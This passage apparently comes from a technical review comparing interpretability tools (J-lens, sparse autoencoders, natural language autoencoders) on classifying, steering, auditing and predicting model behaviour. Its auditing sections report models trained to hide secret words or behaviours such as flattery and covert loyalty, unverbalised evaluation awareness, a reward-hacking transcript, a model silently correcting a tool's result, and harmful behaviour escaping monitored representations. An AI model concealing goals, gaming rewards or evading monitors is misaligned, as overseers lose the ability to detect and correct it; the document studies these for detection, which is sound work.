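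These swaps are weaker evidence than the J-lens swaps. A passage that leads up to "Beethoven" probably also makes the model represent "German", and the template may include part of that representation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the template lens, much like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step. Some words also rank near the top of many readouts where they seem irrelevant.

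Their oracle lens doesn't require choosing the words beforehand. One auxiliary model learns to turn any phrase into a template-like vector and then stays fixed. A second model generates phrases for an activation and is rewarded in training when a non-negative combination of their vectors reconstructs the activation well. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling so that high-variance directions did not dominate. Before Claude had replied to a message about an acetaminophen overdose, one phrase described the dosage as toxic. On a buggy function, the phrases identified both the mistake (deleting keys while iterating) and the error it would cause.

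Phrases can also show how ideas fit together, whereas readers have to infer the connection from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". But the oracle is rewarded for reconstruction, and this reward, like the SAE training objective, doesn't measure effects on the output.

### Number words

Vocabulary readouts may also miss numbers, even though the vocabulary often has tokens for them. All 48 of Gurnee and colleagues' number-word swaps failed, and activations had a lower average cosine similarity with the vectors for number words than with those for any other category. The researchers suggest that Claude may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that do not match their tokens' vectors.

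Neither explanation can hold for every number. Replacing 42 with 63 mid-calculation changed Claude's answer as predicted, so the calculation must have used something close to those tokens' vectors. Claude had computed 42 itself, whereas the number words in the failed swaps were part of the question. That difference may not explain the failures, because the questions about countries also named the country, and those swaps usually worked.

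The lens also lacks vectors for multi-digit numbers in many models because, as Nanda notes, their tokenizers split numbers into single digits. The model probably still has a direction for a number such as 22.

### One row for every "bug"

The unembedding has a single row for "bug", whether the text is about insects or software. Suppose this row is the sum of 2 units along an insect direction and 2 units along a software direction at right angles to it. An activation with 3 units along either direction and none along the other gives "bug" a score of 6, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which meaning is present.

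A single idea can put several related words in the readout. When Claude read a list of 80 animal names, the readout after the first word, "shark", already included "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". In single-category lists like this one, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, before Claude had read most of them. So "whale" in a readout is weak evidence that the model is representing whales in particular. Decomposing the activation into a few J-lens vectors usually gives a less repetitive list than ranking the scores.

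He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, address both problems by training an SAE on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations. Each token's row becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

where $\mu$ is now the average row, at most 256 of the latents $z_{v,i}$ are active in the main reconstruction tests, and $r_v$ is the error. "Bug" can therefore have latents for both of its meanings, and "bug" and "insect" can share one. If a lens passes the vector $\tilde h$ to the unembedding, the difference between the scores of tokens $A$ and $B$ is

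$$\tilde h \cdot (w_A - w_B) = \sum_i (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})(\tilde h \cdot d_i) + \tilde h \cdot (r_A - r_B)$$

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The latents contributed 20.43 to this difference and the error contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from latents about software defects.

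The method is usually less exact. Across 8,009 such differences on six models, the latents gave the right sign and an error below 50% in 72–81% of cases, depending on the model. This was 9–17 percentage points better than the best of six simpler decompositions. Replacing the rows with close approximations can still change the model's predictions. For one small Gemma 4 model, the rebuilt unembedding captured most of the variance in the rows but kept the same top token on only 33% of the activations tested.

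He and colleagues also used the latents to identify the meaning of ambiguous words in new sentences. With eight latents per meaning, accuracy was 90% and 92% on two Qwen models and 80% on a Llama model, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier on the whole vector reached 92–97%. The vector already contained the meaning, but reducing it to a token score had discarded that information.

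This repair only reorganises what the unembedding contains. If no token's row points towards a concept, the new latents will not show it either. They also have some of the same problems as other SAEs, since training with a different random seed divides the rows somewhat differently.

### Tokenizers and fitting texts

The kinds of processing a lens can reveal depend partly on which strings the tokenizer stores as single tokens. Nanda's team found Chinese tokens on ambiguous sentences in Qwen, whose vocabulary has a Chinese token for "what does this mean", a phrase that takes four words in English. Another model might use a similar direction when it reads an ambiguous sentence, but its J-lens would have no single token to label it. The causal evidence for the Chinese tokens is preliminary, but what a lens can reveal would still depend on the vocabulary if they turned out to have no effect.

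A lens's top tokens also depend on the text used to compute it. He et al. computed one J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B from 100 English texts and another from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations from 80 prompts. The top tokens differed on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London. Using 300 texts hardly changed how often the lenses disagreed. On Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 64–100% of prompts, while two lenses computed from different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1–10%.

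Some of these differences are only in labeling. When the two lenses gave different top tokens, the same unembedding latent contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the remaining cases, the lenses may differ in more than language.

This weakens one of Gurnee and colleagues' conclusions. When Claude answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big", which they took as evidence that Claude works partly in English. Replacing the direction for "big" with the one for "long" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long", so the direction seems to represent the concept. But the English label could have come from the texts used to compute the lens.

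### The first third of the layers

In the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so the lens has few independent directions for telling tokens apart. These layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that an average linear map to the distant final layer cannot pick up.

One experiment, which did not use the lens, suggests that the model's processing itself changes at about the depth where the readouts become useful. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 on their scale of 0 to 100, it stayed close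 to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

The early layers may still contain useful information despite this result. After the first few layers, the lens did rank unmixed country names highly. The early layers may also perform computations that later steps depend on, such as combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one person. An SAE can give readable latents at these depths, though many of them mainly track the current word.

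### A count with no number

The most informative gap concerns the number of characters in a line, a variable that the vocabulary has words for. Dehaene and Naccache point out that, according to earlier research, language models count these characters because the count helps them predict when the line will end. Gurnee and colleagues adapted a task from that research and tested Claude on eleven passages with a fixed line width. Claude had to continue the passage, give the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of the word for that number.

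In one example, Claude continued the passage and broke the line at about the right column, but no number appeared in the readout. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote a number. Replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed the two answers to 65 and "S" but did not move the line break.

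The swap had almost nothing to exchange because no number was present, so that last result cannot show whether the line-breaking circuit would respond to a strong number vector. The better evidence is that Claude broke the line correctly while the readout contained no number.

The J-lens would probably miss such a count. Pushing the activation towards a higher count may make a line break more likely, but it need not make Claude more likely to say "forty-six". Averaging over ordinary text, the J-lens might at best link the count's direction to the line-break token, and counts of 40 and 46 would then look much the same.

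An SAE can learn latents for the count regardless of which words the model is disposed to output, provided the count's contribution to the activations is large and frequent enough. This would probably take several latents, each covering a range of counts, because models can represent quantities along curves. The transcoder units for adding a number near 40 to one near 50 show that a sparse dictionary can capture an approximate quantity even when no single word names it. A researcher would still need attribution or ablation to show that the line break depends on such latents.

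The readout can also miss grammatical tense. When Claude read a past-tense passage and predicted a suitable next word, "past" never appeared in the readout, though it did when Claude was asked when the events took place. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

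The readout can also change when a probe barely does. Telling Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python moved "python" up the J-lens ranking but hardly changed the output of a similar probe for Python code. A word in the readout can therefore describe something Claude was told to imagine instead of the text it is reading.

### A missing word or a narrow use?

A variable may be missing from the readout because the model doesn't use it flexibly or because the lens's vocabulary has no word for it. By Nanda's notion of importance, the readout misses something important mainly in the second case.

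To tell them apart, one can keep the text the same and ask a question that requires the variable. If the variable's name then appears in the readout and swapping it changes the answer, the lens has a suitable vector, and the name was missing earlier because of how the model was using the variable. The line count passes this test. The model may still use two directions for the count, one for breaking lines and another, closer to words, that it uses only when asked.

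If the name still does not appear, the next step is to find a direction without using the vocabulary, either from average activations or from an SAE latent, and swap it under several questions. If the answers change as predicted, the model uses the variable flexibly and the lens's vocabulary lacks a word for it. The Tchaikovsky swap is some evidence of this, although it involved only one question and the template may have contained part of the answer. If the swap affects only a routine output, such as the position of a line break, the model uses the variable narrowly. If nothing changes, the direction may be wrong, as can happen with latents that the sparsity penalty has distorted.

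One could try to settle the question of number words by averaging activations over many prompts that involve "three", doing the same for "seven", and repeating the 48 failed swaps with the difference between the averages. If the new swaps succeeded, the tokens' vectors would be the reason the original ones failed.

Narrowly used variables matter more to someone explaining a particular behaviour, since the character count may be what decides where a line ends. They could also matter for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the J-space. Adding words to the vocabulary would not make that behaviour visible.

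## Which method serves better in practice

People use these methods to detect a property in a model's activations, steer the model, improve its training, or work out why it did something strange. A method may do one of these jobs well without finding the variables the model uses, so practical results and causal tests measure different things. The J-lens is much newer than SAEs, so in several older comparisons the logit lens is the only vocabulary readout.

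### Classifying activations

The usual way to detect a property in an activation is to train a probe. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists three studies from 2025 in which SAE latents did worse than supervised methods. In one of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where readable latents ought to help, such as scarce training data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Probes on latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

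Another of the three, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in March 2025. In detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a linear probe on the activations beat probes on SAE latents, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda still considers SAEs useful but limited and flawed. He feels much the same about the J-lens and expects it to help in roughly the same settings.

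SAE latents are a better choice when the user wants a classifier with readable parts. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predicting the outcomes of clinical trials, compares three sets of candidate features from one layer of a model: the latents of an SAE, the activation's own entries with negative values set to zero, and an untrained random dictionary as large as the SAE. The SAE latents detected 58 attributes from expert annotations with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for the random dictionary and 5 for the activation's own entries. In a test of whether a feature's written name describes it accurately, 46% of the SAE latents and 20% of the random directions passed. In a harder version of the test, 25% and 4% passed.

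That is a much wider margin over random directions than Korznikov and colleagues found with Gemma 2 2B. Different scoring methods may explain some of the gap, since *SAE-Audit* measures how many concepts a dictionary covers, while they scored the best latent for each concept. But none of the three sets came from a vocabulary readout.

The J-lens can classify without labels. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared the score with another interpretability method's results at about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, where that method had flagged 198 positions. On these and 594 others, the score had an AUC of 0.853, which is the probability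 that a flagged position scores higher than an unflagged one.

This is impressive for two words, but they would make a poor alarm because flagged positions are so rare. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at this AUC a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the others. Over the whole set, that means about 99 correct alarms and 6,500 false ones.

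The score did better at comparing whole groups of transcripts. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. However, four of the sixteen evaluations scored no higher than ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of these experiments included a trained probe, which would be the natural method to compare it with.

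### Steering

The steering benchmark AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, also tested methods other than SAEs, and prompting the model did best. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored slightly more than 1 out of 2, about twice the best score that Arad and colleagues got by filtering latents for their effect on the output. Choosing better latents therefore closes only part of the gap.

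*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can choose the right latents. Each agent receives a concept and a fixed SAE, writes test texts, compares candidate latents and submits one. The benchmark then measures how highly the latent ranks by activation, how selectively it responds to the concept, and how well it steers. Among the ten agents tested, a different model led on each measure: Opus on rank, Kimi on selectivity and Grok 4.6 on steering. The agent best at finding the latent most active on a concept is evidently not always the best at finding one that steers the model toward it.

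The J-lens has a vector for each token, so nobody has to search for the right one. However, many of AxBench's concepts are short descriptions, and the J-lens has no vectors for those.

*SAEBench* (2025) scores more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. It found that lower reconstruction error at a given L0 does not reliably improve results on the more practical measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed slightly worse but separated concepts better. These results help in choosing between SAEs, but they don't show whether an SAE or a lens works better. The test on prompts with known intermediates, where the J-lens beat the other lenses, doesn't show this either, because it included no SAEs.

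### Giving credit to tokens during training

SAEs have also been used in reinforcement learning. In a common method for training models on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a question and a program checks each final answer. Every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, whether it was part of a decisive step or filler. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to distribute the credit more finely.

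They run a trained SAE on the model's activation at every token and compare the resulting latent values between answers to the same question. For a given token, let $s^+$ be its average similarity to the best-matching tokens in the other correct answers, and $s^-$ the same for the incorrect ones. With $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect answers, the token's score is

$$S = \frac{2\min(C, I)}{C + I}\,(s^+ - s^-)$$

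If two of eight answers are correct, the fraction is 0.5, and a token with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.1. The method normalises the scores and adds them to the usual credit, so tokens that resemble those in correct answers gain credit and tokens that resemble those in incorrect answers lose it. If all or none of the answers are correct, there is nothing to compare and training proceeds as usual.

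Zhao and colleagues tested this with three small open models on six mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Adding the SAE to the algorithms improved average accuracy by up to 6.63% on mathematics and up to 5.57% on programming. The finished model does not need the SAE, so the extra computation is limited to training.

This is a useful result for SAEs, and it did not require interpreting any latents. It is weaker evidence that the latents are the model's variables, because the score depends on which tokens have similar latents, and a token may resemble those in correct answers without having helped to produce one. The comparison with the unmodified algorithms also combines the effect of the SAE with the effect of comparing tokens across answers. Running the same procedure on raw activations, a random dictionary and J-lens scores would separate these effects and compare both methods on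 the same task.

### Extracting a secret word

Researchers have compared SAEs and the logit lens more directly on models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo game, a model gives hints about a word it was trained never to say. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that both methods can detect the word. The logit lens often gave it a high probability in the middle and later layers. In the model whose word was "smile", an SAE latent for smiling was strongly active on several tokens of a reply that didn't contain the word.

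*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) applied the two methods at the same middle layer and gave the results to a second model, which was allowed one guess at the Taboo word. It also compared them on a hidden constraint on the model's replies and on the user's gender, which the model knew but would not reveal. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that, among methods that read activations, those based on the logit lens did best on the word and the constraint, and those based on SAEs did best on the gender.

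It makes sense that a vocabulary readout would do well when the secret is a word. A missing word is less likely to explain the gender result, because "male" and "female" are both common.

These secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Nanda warns that this kind of training can make a model represent the planted subject constantly. In Taboo, the model needs the word to produce sensible hints, so the word should be active throughout. A real model's reasons for an odd action may appear at only a few positions, and an auditor would not know beforehand that the answer was a single word.

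### An auditor with one extra tool

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

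Chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations, by having another model write many openings for the target to complete. SAEs and the logit lens both gave little benefit on any type of target, and neither was usefully better than the other. This is one of the fairer comparisons between the two approaches because both read layer 50 on 50 generic prompts.

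Activations from generic prompts contained useful information about the hidden behaviour in at least some cases. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, were also given activations from 50 generic prompts, and they beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often made little use of a tool, could not separate its informative output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. An expert might do better with the same lists than the agents did.

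The J-lens might also have done better than the logit lens here. These models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, so layer 50 is about 62% of the way through. In Claude, the logit lens only begins to show useful intermediates at roughly that depth, while the J-lens shows them from about 38%.

### The direct contest

In an appendix to their paper, Gurnee and colleagues describe an experiment that gives the same auditing agent the J-lens, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

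An NLA represents an activation in ordinary English instead of with an SAE's dictionary of directions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it, one copy of the language model receives the activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. A second network rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. Training was unstable when both networks started as copies of the model, so the developers first fine-tuned them on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

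Good reconstruction does not ensure a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a similar decoder. In that experiment, the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that, because the two networks learn together, the first may produce made-up details that the second learns to use.

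For the contest, the agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented while producing them. It could query its tool at any token position. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each claim, and a language model judge gave each claim up to ten points, half for the right answer and half for the quality of the evidence. In one transcript, a calculator returned a wrong result and the model reported the correct one without comment. In another, the model wrote the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit.

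The agent with the J-lens did modestly better than the agent with the SAE on four claims and worse on one. Compared with the NLA, it did about as well or slightly better on four of the six transcripts. It fell well behind on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Language switching | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In the reward hacking case, the model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The agent assessed the claim that the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called suggestive but inconclusive. That seems fair, since the evidence was only three unconnected words. Nanda similarly argues that "reward" is ambiguous and that single tokens may be a poor way to express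 this idea.

In the language switching case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early, so the agent answered that no such representation existed and lost points.

The agent may have been right, but the reference answers came from the earlier paper on NLAs, whose researchers had used NLA output to work out what the model was representing. The NLA's scores of 10.0 and 9.9 therefore mainly show that the agent could find the same evidence again. If an NLA had wrongly described the user as Russian, the NLA would have scored well for repeating the mistake, and the J-lens would have lost points for correctly finding nothing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the reference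 answers depend on a tool that may be unreliable.

The comparison between the J-lens and the SAE is less circular, since neither supplied the answers. But the claims probably still favour the J-lens somewhat, because each began as something an NLA could express in English. An SAE may capture variables that the J-lens does not, such as the position of a digit in a page range, but these were unlikely to become claims.

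The setup also put the J-lens at a disadvantage, because the agent was instructed to put more trust in ideas that appeared at several layers, but the tool returned only layer 71, to match the NLA. Nanda interprets the overall result as the J-lens being moderately better than SAEs and comparable to NLAs in some settings, and calls it noisy but directionally useful. The noise matters more than the direction here, since there were only six transcripts and the margin over the SAE was small.

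NLAs have had some success where the answer does not depend on another NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the model it was trained from. The NLA's description revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Can the tools predict what a model will do?

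In August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) published a better test in *Would this change your answer?*, which scores the tools against something the researchers can measure. They looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations, then edited the prompts to see what changed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

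A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed the rate by 15 points or less. The predictor either worked from the text alone or could also call an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times.

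None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions about either of the two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the predictor, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the target model had memorised, but they misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit.

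Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain at least part of this. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The tools did not include the J-lens, which would probably have had the same difficulty, because a ranked list of words cannot show that one thing caused another. The SAE returned the 15 most active latents at each position, with labels. In the filtering experiments, activation was a worse guide to a latent's effects than attribution. The result therefore counts against reading an SAE's most active latents, but latents ranked by attribution might still have helped.

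### What each method costs

Computing the J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, and each pass gives gradients for every layer at once. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, ten prompts of 128 tokens take 40,960 backward passes, and the full set of 1,000 prompts takes more than four million. Ten prompts work almost as well, so few users will need all 1,000. Nanda's team took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors to compute a lens from four prompts for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model than the one in its main replication. A coding agent with access to the paper did most of the replication competently, though Nanda recommends checking such work.

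SAEs require a separate training run for each layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for a single layer of a very small model. An SAE with 65,536 latents on a 4,096-dimensional layer has 537 million encoder and decoder weights, 32 times as many as one layer's J-lens matrix. Someone then has to label the latents, whereas each J-lens vector already corresponds to a token.

The J-lens takes less compute to set up than an SAE, but reading an activation takes about the same amount with either method. The J-lens matrix is small, but scoring a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes another 524 million multiplications per activation, compared with 268 million for the SAE's encoder. For models such as Gemma 2, researchers can download pretrained SAEs, which leaves the J-lens with little advantage in compute. NLAs take the most compute of the three to build because they require training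 two networks, at least one of them a full copy of the model.

The J-lens also leaves its designer fewer choices that affect the result. An SAE's latents depend on its width, its L0, its sparsity rule and even its random seed. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of computing the J-lens, such as taking the median over prompts instead of the mean, or holding attention patterns fixed, and got fairly consistent results. The language of the texts makes more difference, at least to the labels, as He and colleagues found with English and Chinese.

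Using the lens as a detector again requires researchers to choose layers and words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether J-lens probabilities can distinguish the behaviour of a model that recognises tests without mentioning it. The researchers fixed the layers beforehand to the range reported by Gurnee and colleagues, but tried several lists of words, including one set in three sizes. Anyone who tries enough lists will find one that separates two groups by chance, so the choice of words needs confirming on new data, as a choice of latents does.

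### From a guess to a tested explanation

Nanda expects the J-lens to help much more with generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than with validating them. In one case study by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude read fabricated search results and the lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection". Nanda writes that he would not have guessed on first reading that the model was treating the text as a prompt injection, an attempt to give it hostile instructions through text it reads. He expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens turned out useless in any particular investigation, but he thinks almost no interpretability method does better.

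It is sensible to start with a method that takes little effort and gives a short list, because a false lead at this stage wastes only the time needed to test it. SAEs are worth the extra effort if nothing on the list is plausible, or if the missing concept may not have a word of its own, the case where Peng and colleagues' argument for discovery applies.

Confirming a hypothesis requires an experiment, and the right one depends on what the hypothesis is about. If it concerns something in the prompt, editing the prompt is usually simplest. For example, renaming two parameters settled the question about Gemma's mistake without access to activations. If the hypothesis concerns an intermediate result with a single-token name, a J-lens swap can test a specific prediction about the new answer. For a variable with no such name, a researcher can use attribution to find SAE latents and then ablate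 or patch them.

Sparse dictionaries are also better for tracing a whole computation. Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors for the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The graph needed no training, and every unit came labeled. It showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, along with "doubled". But 21 appeared already computed, with no visible contribution from the 4, and swapping the vector for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. Most of the influence on the output came from parts of the activation that no J-lens vector accounted for. Gurnee and colleagues describe such graphs as markedly less complete than those built from sparse dictionaries.

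The two methods can also be combined. One SAE latent in Claude was most active on technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so its top texts might have suggested the label "technical exposition". The J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for its direction. On closer inspection, its texts included hoaxes and April Fools' science papers, and it was also active on the blackmail test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the latent there, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28. The suppression may partly have made the model less likely to write words such as "fake", so the experiment does not prove that the model uses the latent to judge whether a situation is real. Still, applying the J-lens to the SAE latent produced a hypothesis that was not obvious from the top texts, and researchers could test it by suppressing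 the latent.
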